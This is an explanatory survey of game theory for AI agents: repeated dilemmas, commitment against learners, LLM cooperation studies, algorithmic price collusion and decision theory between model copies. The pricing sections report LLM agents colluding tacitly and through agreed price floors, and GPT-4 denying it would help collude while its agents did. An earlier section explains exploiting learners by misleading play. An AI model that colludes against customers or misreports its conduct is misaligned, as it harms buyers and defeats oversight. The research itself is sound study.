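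In a single round, an agent gets nothing back for a token it spends on punishment, so keeping the token is strictly dominant. If every agent takes its dominant action, nobody enforces the rules. Most of the models without reasoning training joined the group with sanctions almost every time, but they used their tokens mainly to give rewards. Llama 3.3 70B punished about once for every 17 rewards, while people in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The o1-mini agents chose the group with sanctions in only 28% of their decisions.

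An agent can often avoid the conflict by helping to set up an institution before it has to act. The selfish agents in *CoopEval* proposed and accepted contracts because it served their own interests. If a contract takes effect only when everyone accepts it, an agent can accept without having to make a sacrifice while others free-ride. But this works only if the agents can enforce the contract.

Without one, the principal has to decide how much other people's losses matter. In the seven-agent game, an agent loses about 0.77 tokens for each token it contributes, and the others gain about 1.37 in total. If the principal values someone else's token at more than about 0.56 of its own, contributing everything becomes strictly dominant for an agent that correctly represents those values. If the principal values it at less than that, a faithful agent will contribute nothing.

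## Does the dominant action stay best when others can respond?

Agents that meet a free-rider again can stop contributing. The payoffs of a single round don't include what the free-rider then loses, so an action can be strictly dominant in every stage game and still be a poor choice over the whole interaction.

### A partner who never forgives

Suppose an agent and its partner play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The partner plays *grim trigger*, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever.

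The agent's *discount factor*, δ, is the weight it gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. It lies between 0 and 1. It can represent impatience, or the probability that there will be another round at all. The agent's two main options are then worth:

- always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- always defecting: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in each round.

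The threshold in any Prisoner's Dilemma is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting and for mutual defection. For the two agents on the network link, it is 1/3. In the version where mutual cooperation yields 1,000 and exploiting a cooperator yields 1,002, it is about 0.002, so even an agent that barely cares about the future should cooperate with this partner.

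A more forgiving partner is easier to exploit. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth more than steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3.

An agent that judges itself by regret would not notice what it loses by defecting. Over 10,000 rounds against grim trigger, always defecting earns 10,004 points, compared with 30,000 for always cooperating. But the defector's regret is zero, because defecting was the best reply to each move the partner actually made.

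Learning algorithms have made this mistake in practice. *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2005) reported that nearly all multi-agent learning algorithms of the time ended in mutual defection when they played the repeated dilemma against copies of themselves. An algorithm that models only the partner's current behavior exploits a cooperator because it does not predict that the partner will soon defect too. The paper's own algorithm, an early form of shaping how others learn, also estimated how the partner would react, and it reached cooperation.

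### No strategy is best against every partner

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that chooses an action after each possible history. Always defecting is not a dominant strategy, and if δ is above 0.5, no other strategy is either. Considering two possible partners is enough to prove this.

- Against grim trigger, a strategy that opens with defection can earn at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because the partner defects from then on. Always cooperating earns more.
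- Against a partner who always defects, a strategy that opens with cooperation gets 0 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round. Always defecting earns 1 more.

Every strategy has to open with one action or the other, so none can be a best reply to both partners. A strategy that opens at random isn't a best reply to either. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gives the general result as its first proposition, which is that if the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of what strategy the other player uses.

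The agent therefore needs a belief about its partner again, although a rough one may be enough. With δ at 0.9, opening with defection earns 16 points less than opening with cooperation against grim trigger, but 1 point more against a constant defector. If these are the only two possible partners, the agent should open with cooperation whenever it thinks the probability of grim trigger is above 1/17, or about 6%. With δ at 0.6, the two differences are the same size, so the probability has to be above one half.

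Equilibrium reasoning does not settle the choice either. In the repeated game, two agents that always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, but so are two that follow grim trigger if δ is at least 0.5. As 't Hoen and colleagues point out, many repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, and the theory offers little guidance on which one the agents should play. Repetition thus turns a game with an obvious answer into one where agents have to settle on the same equilibrium, as on the road without traffic rules. Sellers that reset their prices every day face a similar problem.

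### When the last round is known

Agents seem to have no reason to cooperate if both know when the game will end. Suppose they will play exactly ten rounds and count every point equally. No rounds follow round 10, so defecting is dominant again. If both will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, they should defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. This reasoning is called *backward induction*, and two agents that follow it earn 10 points each instead of the 30 they would earn by always cooperating.

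The table shows what three strategies earn over the ten rounds.

| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| **Cooperate until betrayed, but defect in round 10** | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| **Cooperate until betrayed, even in round 10** | 30 | 30 | 9 |

Against grim trigger, an agent that follows backward induction earns 14 points, when it could have earned 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that its partner reasons the same way.

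Those assumptions accumulate as they did in the guessing game. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs to defect in round 10. To defect in round 9, it must also expect the partner to defect in round 10 whatever happens, which follows if the partner is rational. To defect in round 8, it must also expect the partner to have worked this out about the agent. Defecting in round 1 requires nine of these assumptions, each building on the last. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that rationality alone rules out only strictly dominated strategies. In the ten-round game, that excludes cooperating unconditionally to the end, but not cooperating for nine rounds.

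An agent gains by defecting one round before its partner plans to, but not by defecting many rounds before. If the partner plans to start defecting in round 10, or right after a betrayal if one comes sooner, copying that plan earns 28 points, defecting from round 9 earns 30, and defecting from round 1 earns only 14.

If the partner cooperates in round 1, the agent has seen a move that backward induction ruled out. It can treat the move as a mistake and continue to defect, or conclude that the partner may be willing to reciprocate. The agent can't determine from the payoffs which interpretation is right.

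The argument works backward from the last round, so it doesn't apply when the players don't know which round will be the last. Axelrod (2000) describes the resulting "shadow of the future" as the basis for cooperation, even among egoists.

### Committing to a dominated action

Others can also respond within a single round if they see an agent's commitment before they choose. The game below is an example from Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), with one point added to each of the row agent's payoffs. The row agent's payoffs are listed first.

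| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U is strictly dominant for the row agent, since it earns 1 more than D in both columns. The other agent expects U and plays L, so the row agent gets 2. If the row agent visibly commits to D, the other agent does better by playing R, so the row agent gets 3. This is possible because dominance compares the row agent's payoffs with the other agent's action held fixed, and the commitment changes that action.

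The other agent must see the commitment, and the row agent must be unable to reverse it. Conitzer notes that merely announcing D would not work, because the row agent would still gain a point by switching to U. The other agent would anticipate this and play L. If the row agent then played D anyway, it would get 1, its worst payoff.

The row agent can do even better by committing to a random mixture. If it plays D 51% of the time and U otherwise, the other agent still prefers R, and the row agent averages 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 4 = 3.49. Its payoff approaches 3.5 as the probability of D falls toward one half. The other agent must know the probabilities but not the result of each draw, because if it saw the result, it would answer every U with L.

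The most an agent can earn by committing in this way is called the *Stackelberg value*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The agent has to know the other agent's payoffs to find the right commitment. For example, if the other agent preferred L in both rows, committing to D would earn 1 instead of 2. Committing to a fixed action also doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other agent will defect regardless.

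### Opponents that learn

Against a learning opponent, an agent may not need a formal commitment, because its record of play can serve as one. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an agent can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated.

The agent plays a mixture that makes the desired reply strictly best for the learner, so low regret limits how often the learner can play anything else. In the game above, if the agent plays D 55% of the time, R earns the learner 0.1 more per round than L. The regret of multiplicative weights over 10,000 rounds is at most about 59, as given earlier, so a learner using it plays L in at most about 590 rounds on average.

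| Agent's play in every round | Learner's eventual reply | Agent's average over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| U, the dominant action | L | at most 2.01 |
| D | R | at least 2.99 |
| D with probability 55%, otherwise U | R | at least 3.33 |

The same effect let owners in the second-price auctions profit by exaggerating their values.

If the learner has only two actions, as here, Deng and colleagues prove that no scheme can earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value over a long game. With three actions, an agent can sometimes beat it by misleading the learner. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the payoffs are these, the agent's first:

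| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Bottom is weakly dominant for the agent, but if it always plays Bottom, the learner settles on Middle and the agent gets −2 per round. The Stackelberg value is 0, and the agent can do better than that by playing Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000.

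Suppose the learner plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. During the first half, it plays Left, which builds a lead of 50 points over Right, while Middle's total falls to −5,000. Once the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total rises by only 1 point per round, so it takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for about 4,950 rounds, and the agent averages 0.99 over the whole game. Deng and colleagues prove that such a switch also works against mean-based algorithms such as multiplicative weights.

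The learner earns about 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. A learner with low swap regret would be protected, because replacing Right with Middle would have gained it about a point in each of those 4,950 rounds. Against such learners, the agent cannot earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

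These results are less useful to an agent that doesn't know the other players' payoffs. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* assumes that the agent knows the learner's payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that an agent can discover the right commitment through play, but if the learner is mean-based, the number of rounds this takes may grow exponentially with the number of actions. The guarantee is also weaker with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the agent earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value.

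### What language models do in repeated games

Language models differ widely in how they treat a partner they will meet again. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma gave the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the length as ten rounds.

GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%. These figures combine ten cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition. Some of the gap may therefore reflect their different opponents. But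 in the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 100% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.4%, and opponents cannot explain that difference because neither side had yet seen the other move.

Affonso identifies three patterns at the end of ten-round games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 1% | 1% |

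Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even when nobody could punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then always defected. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games, according to research that Affonso cites.

In the ten-round dilemma, these patterns roughly match the three strategies in the earlier table. Against grim trigger, cooperating in the last round gives up only 2 points, while defecting from the start gives up 18. GPT-5 Nano's pattern of taking the stage game's dominant action therefore scores lowest of the three against a partner who reciprocates, although it scores highest against one who always cooperates.

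Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He acknowledges that they may instead not be applying backward induction. Their cooperation is conditional. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), which rewards partners for defecting.

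Cooperation also changed sharply between versions of similar models:

| Model line | Older version | Next version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Mini** | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| **OpenAI, full size** | GPT-4.1: 53.7% | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| **Google, Flash** | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |
| **Google, Pro** | Gemini 3: 56.2% | Gemini 3.1: 35.7% | |
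| **Anthropic, Opus** | Claude 4.5: 70.4% | Claude 4.6: 71.5% | |

The frontier models' figures are less precise because each is based on fewer than 100 games. Even so, we can't reliably predict the next version's results from its developer or from the direction of that developer's last change. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the changes between versions are more informative than the figures themselves.

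The wording of a task can also affect cooperation. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in English and Vietnamese. They also multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1 or 10, which changes neither the dominant action nor the threshold for δ. Cooperation still varied with payoff size and language, and the models shifted toward defection at the end of the games.

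A company that deploys a model without specifying how it should treat repeat partners is therefore relying on default behavior that may change with the next update. For example, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini could shift a purchasing agent from cooperating about half the time to almost always defecting, and suppliers who reciprocate would then defect too.

The company can test for this by running each new version against partners that always cooperate, always defect, or punish defection, using its own payoffs and the languages its agent will work in. It should vary whether the prompt reveals the last round. It should also record cooperation in each round, because an average doesn't show when an agent defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates 56% of the time on average, but a partner who trusts it in a known final round will get nothing.

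## Do agents that avoid dominated prices also avoid collusion?

A buyer and a supplier can both gain from reciprocating, but when competing sellers reciprocate, their customers pay higher prices. Sellers who watch each other's prices can punish every discount, and this may keep prices high even without an agreement. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Learning agents that reliably drop dominated prices end up competing instead, but only if every seller uses such an agent.

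### The pricing game

Most of this research uses a market in which two sellers set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit costs $1 to make. A lower price attracts more customers but not all of them, because some prefer the other product anyway. If the sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1].

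The 2 stands for product quality, the 4 for customers' sensitivity to price, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit per customer is this share multiplied by its margin, *p*₁ − 1.

If both sellers charge the *competitive price*, about $1.47, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each earn $22.3 per 100 customers. If both charge the *monopoly price*, about $1.92, they maximize their combined profit and each earn $33.8. The table shows one seller's profit per 100 customers when only three prices are available.

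| | Rival charges $1.50 | Rival charges $1.70 | Rival charges $1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $1.50** | 23.4 | 31.6 | 37.4 |
| **Seller charges $1.70** | 19.8 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| **Seller charges $1.90** | 13.6 | 23.1 | 33.7 |

No price is dominant, because $1.50 is best in the first two columns and $1.70 is best in the last. But $1.90 is dominated, since $1.70 earns more in every column. Once both sellers have ruled out $1.90, $1.50 earns more than $1.70 in both remaining columns. Iterated elimination therefore leaves only $1.50, although each seller would earn $10.30 more if both charged $1.90.

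Nisan and Zerah prove that elimination also works with a longer list of prices. At each step, the highest remaining price is dominated by the next one down, and the lowest by the next one up, until only prices near the competitive one are left. If neighboring prices are at most 4 cents apart, every surviving price is within 8 cents of $1.47.

### Algorithms that learned to collude

The best-known evidence of collusion comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a score for each price in each *state*, which here means the two prices charged in the previous round. After each round, it moves the score of the price it has just charged toward

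profit in this round + δ × the best score available in the next state,

where δ is the discount factor. With δ at 0.95, the sellers captured between 70% and 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, depending on how they learned and explored. In the main setting, they captured about 85% with two sellers and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

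The table above shows why such punishments work only on patient sellers. If both sellers charge $1.90, one can gain $6.3 by cutting its price to $1.70. Suppose that both then charge $1.50 for one round before returning to $1.90. The seller that cut its price loses $10.3 in that round. After discounting, this loss is $9.8 if δ is 0.95, which is more than the gain, but only $3.6 if δ is 0.35. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the captured share to 16%, and the spacing of the available prices could account for most of that 16%.

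These algorithms took 850,000 rounds on average to learn in a typical setting, or 97 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that newer algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or less than six years of hourly price changes. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

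### Language models as sellers

Language models can set high prices without such a training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit in the same market. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents still charged $1.79 on average, and their profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

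The prospect of retaliation seems to be part of why the agents price high. When Fish and colleagues replaced a GPT-4 agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price was about 4 cents higher on average.

The newest results differ widely between models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in a similar market and used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Groups of Claude agents captured 79% of the gap, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away too many customers, so high prices alone don't prove successful collusion.

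Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets because they charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so its high prices can't have depended on swift punishment alone.

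Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by round 3 the agents had agreed on price floors.

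When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit price floor, which is harder to explain in any other way. Anthropic reported no price levels for the test, and sellers with identical costs might also match prices in a competitive market.

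### Learners that avoid dominated prices

Nisan and Zerah asked which learning algorithms are certain not to collude. They call an action *empirically dominated* if a single alternative would have earned more in all but a small share of the rounds so far. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if it almost never plays such actions in the long run, whatever the other agents do. This means that for any rate above zero, there must be some cutoff for that "small share" at which the learner eventually plays empirically dominated actions no more often than that rate.

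Avoiding dominated prices is a modest requirement, because a seller has to drop a price only if another would have done better in almost every past round. It may keep charging a price that would have done worse than another in 70% of those rounds.

Nisan and Zerah's main theorem states that if every agent in a game is domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play actions removed by iterated elimination goes to zero. (This covers only actions that a single alternative dominates, not those that only a random mixture dominates.) In the three-price market, the sellers get there in two steps:

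1. Charging $1.70 would have earned more than $1.90 in every round, whatever the rival charged, so both sellers almost stop charging $1.90.
2. Charging $1.70 earns more than $1.50 only when the rival charges $1.90. As those rounds become rare, $1.50 would have won in nearly all rounds, so both sellers almost stop charging $1.70 as well.

With two such sellers and a finer list of prices, the same process brings prices close to $1.47. The theorem gives no limit on how many rounds this takes, and iterated elimination can be extremely slow in some games. But in Nisan and Zerah's simulations of this market, with 15 possible prices, multiplicative weights reached the competitive price within a million rounds.

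Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding:

- *Fictitious play*, which always plays the best response to how often the others have taken each action in the past.
- All mean-based algorithms. Those designed for a fixed number of rounds have to restart periodically, with each run twice as long as the last.
- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time, although this version is not mean-based.
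- Every algorithm with no swap regret.
- Any combination that runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of a limited number of situations, such as each pair of prices in the previous round.

### Why low regret is not enough

Ordinary no-regret learners are not on the list because some of them can collude. Nisan and Zerah prove this for a simpler market in which production costs nothing and every customer buys from one of the two sellers. The competitive price in this market is $2, which earns each seller $1 per customer.

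Suppose both sellers charge $3 in ten rounds out of eleven and $30 in the other. They split the customers equally, so each earns $1.50 per customer in the $3 rounds and $15 in the $30 round, for an average of $2.73. A seller that always charged a little less than $3 would have averaged at most $1.66, because it would have earned so little in the $30 round. The best fixed price is about $26.75, at which a seller would have sold almost nothing in the $3 rounds and averaged $2.34. Neither seller has any regret, although both always charge well above the competitive price.

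The schedule is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so no-regret learners built to follow it could keep doing so indefinitely. Nisan and Zerah show that similar schedules can sustain prices above any chosen level. A learner with no swap regret would abandon this schedule, since charging $26.75 instead of $30 in the expensive rounds would have raised its profit in those rounds from $15 to about $25.75.

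### Why Q-learning escapes the result

Q-learning is not domination-avoiding, but memory is not the reason. A domination-avoiding seller that remembers the last prices and runs a separate learner for each combination of them will still end up competing. By the same argument, two such sellers could not sustain a price floor by exchanging messages from a limited list, because each seller's learner would still evaluate a price by its profit in that round, regardless of the message received.

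Q-learning adds the value of the next state to the current round's profit. A Q-learning seller can therefore learn that a discount leads to a price war and keep charging $1.90, even though $1.70 would have earned more in every round so far.

This foresight doesn't always lead to collusion. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that sufficiently patient Q-learners with a memory of recent rounds can settle on almost any outcome that gives each agent more than the minimum the others could force on it. They reach it with high probability if their scores start close enough to those that support it. These outcomes can be competitive or collusive. The proof doesn't predict which one agents will reach from an arbitrary start, so the evidence that Q-learners tend toward high prices comes from simulations.

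### What short-sightedness costs

Avoiding dominated actions protects customers, but it also prevents useful cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a domination-avoiding agent has to stop cooperating almost entirely, even with a partner that plays grim trigger. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of such agents and compare them to people who fail the "marshmallow test" of delaying gratification. They note that cooperation between agents is highly desirable in areas such as network routing and autonomous navigation.

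An agent cannot resolve this conflict from its own payoffs. If $1.50 and $1.90 were the only prices in the table, the market would be a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 37.4, 33.7, 23.4 and 13.6. These payoffs do not show that cooperation harms customers, so designers have to decide where short-sighted learning is appropriate. For example, a retailer could use a short-sighted learner to set prices against its competitors and a patient agent to deal with its suppliers.

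A narrower option is to keep a patient learner but remove its incentive to collude. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds a penalty to the agent's learning rule and proves that collusion sustained by threats is then no longer a stable result of learning. But useful cooperation in repeated games often depends on threats too, so a designer would probably have to apply the penalty only to dealings with competitors.

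### Could the law require such learners?

Hartline asks whether regulators should restrict which pricing algorithms sellers use, and how they could enforce such a rule. Current law focuses on explicit agreements and generally permits tacit collusion. If a rule required algorithms that avoid dominated prices, regulators would not need to prove an agreement or intent.

A regulator could look for violations by estimating what other prices would have earned in each past round, then counting how often the seller charged a price that would have earned less than one particular alternative in almost every earlier round. Colluding Q-learners would fail this test. Sellers that overprice by mistake would also fail it, but their customers are paying too much as well. The test requires a good estimate of demand, and a clean record would not prove that an algorithm is domination-avoiding against every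 possible rival. The regulator would have to inspect the algorithm to establish that.

The rule would also have to cover every seller in a market. If one seller is exempt and always charges $1.60, a rival that avoids dominated prices will settle on its best response, about $1.53. The exempt seller then earns $23.6 per 100 customers instead of $22.3, its rival earns $27.8, and customers pay more to both.

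A seller could comply with the rule and still get around it by giving its own algorithm false information, as owners do in second-price auctions. If the seller reports a unit cost of $1.19 instead of $1, the equilibrium for the reported costs has the same prices of $1.60 and $1.53. Regulators would therefore have to check the costs sellers enter as well as the algorithms.

A weaker rule, no-regret learning, may be enough to avoid collusion in markets with many sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites an earlier result on a simple pricing game. When every seller in the game uses a no-regret algorithm, the market price approaches the competitive level as the number of sellers grows.

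Language models are much harder to regulate in this way, because nobody has shown that they are domination-avoiding and a prompt may not make them short-sighted. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was $1.69 with or without this instruction, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often with it. Asking a model whether it would help a seller collude isn't a reliable check either. GPT-4 answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had set collusive prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

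A requirement is therefore most practical for dedicated pricing software whose learning rule a regulator can read. A seller could still use a language model for other tasks, such as writing product descriptions, and set prices with an algorithm that meets the requirement.

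## Does dominance reasoning hold between copies of the same model?

Many agents that meet in a market or on a network will run the same language model. Dominance reasoning compares an agent's actions while holding the other agent's choice fixed, but two copies given the same input tend to make the same choice. If an agent's partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is certain to match its choice, the agent gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

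Cooperating can be the better choice even if the match is imperfect. Suppose the agent expects its partner to match its choice with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is 3*q* if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, if it defects. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the agent should calculate this way. Under *evidential decision theory*, it should, because an action's value is the payoff the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Under *causal decision theory*, only an action's effects count. Neither copy's choice causes the other's, so the agent should use the same probability that its partner cooperates when evaluating both actions, and defecting has the higher expected payoff, as usual.

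### Newcomb's problem

The dispute grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A person may take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

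Taking both boxes is strictly dominant, since the open box adds $1,000 whatever the closed one contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000.

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The connection is easiest to see with the payoffs that Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) use in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*:

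| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

The partner's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's payoff, like the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and the agent's own defection adds 1, like the thousand. A similar partner takes the place of the predictor. Lewis still thought the agent should defect.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion in 1983. He called thinkers *superrational* if they assume that others who reason equally well about the same symmetric problem will arrive at the same answer. Such thinkers compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, so they cooperate.

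### The best reply on each side

Defenders of causal reasoning object that the evidential agent mistakes a sign of a good outcome for a way to bring it about. Kundu and colleagues quote a test question in which a gene causes both heart attacks and waking up late. Waking up late is therefore a sign of higher heart attack risk, but setting an alarm would not lower that risk. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates in order to have a cooperative partner makes the same mistake as someone who sets an alarm to protect their heart.

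Defenders of evidential reasoning can answer that the gene damages the heart however a person reasons about alarms, while two copies choose alike because they reason alike. If one copy is convinced by an argument for defecting, the other will be too. They can also point out that two evidential copies earn 3 each, while two causal copies earn 1 each. Defenders of causal reasoning reply that the evidential agent was just lucky to have a cooperative partner, and would have earned 5 by defecting against it.

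A third approach, *functional decision theory*, treats the choice as the output of a procedure that both copies run, so the agent chooses the best output for that procedure to give. This also favors cooperation between copies. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theory requires working out what would have happened if a fixed program had given a different output, and that nobody has yet defined this mathematically.

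The dispute matters less to a developer than to an agent in the middle of a game. Training a model affects every copy of it, so if the developer cares about all its users, causal reasoning also favors a model that cooperates with itself. An owner who controls only one copy, however, can earn 5 instead of 3 by instructing it to defect, but then the two agents no longer have the same input.

### How language models treat a similar partner

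Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models resolve this dilemma. Each model played a single round with the payoffs above and had to maximize its own points. The researchers told each model that its partner had the same information and that the partner's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Each model made every decision ten times.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
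|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Rose from 0% to 100%, with the switch to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Stayed at 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both actions throughout and rose slowly |

Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, in line with the single-round results of Tewolde and colleagues.

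The models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind each decision. Every model treated its own payoff as important, and the models rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

Knowing that two agents will choose the same action doesn't determine which action they will choose. Claude Haiku 4.5 used similarity to justify both cooperating and defecting. At 80% similarity, it sometimes calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. At 100%, it argued that two identical reasoners would both recognize that defecting is dominant, and so defect.

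Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference. But some models cooperated at lower similarity when cooperating gave the partner a larger benefit and reduced the cooperator's own payoff by the same amount as before. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10 instead of 2, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was still 1 higher, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%. Cooperation was less common in a public goods game with three agents, where only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at 60% similarity, and Claude never contributed.

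The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When it described the partner as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar," Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

These results may not carry over to stronger models. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to have more favorable attitudes toward evidential decision theory.

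### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for agents that reason this way. Suppose that two agents follow the same strategy *s*, and one considers switching to *s*′. It expects its partner to make the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity between them, and otherwise to keep playing *s*. The strategy *s* is a *similarity equilibrium* if no switch would raise the agent's expected payoff:

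*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *b* *s*′ + (1 − *b*) *s*) for every *s*′.

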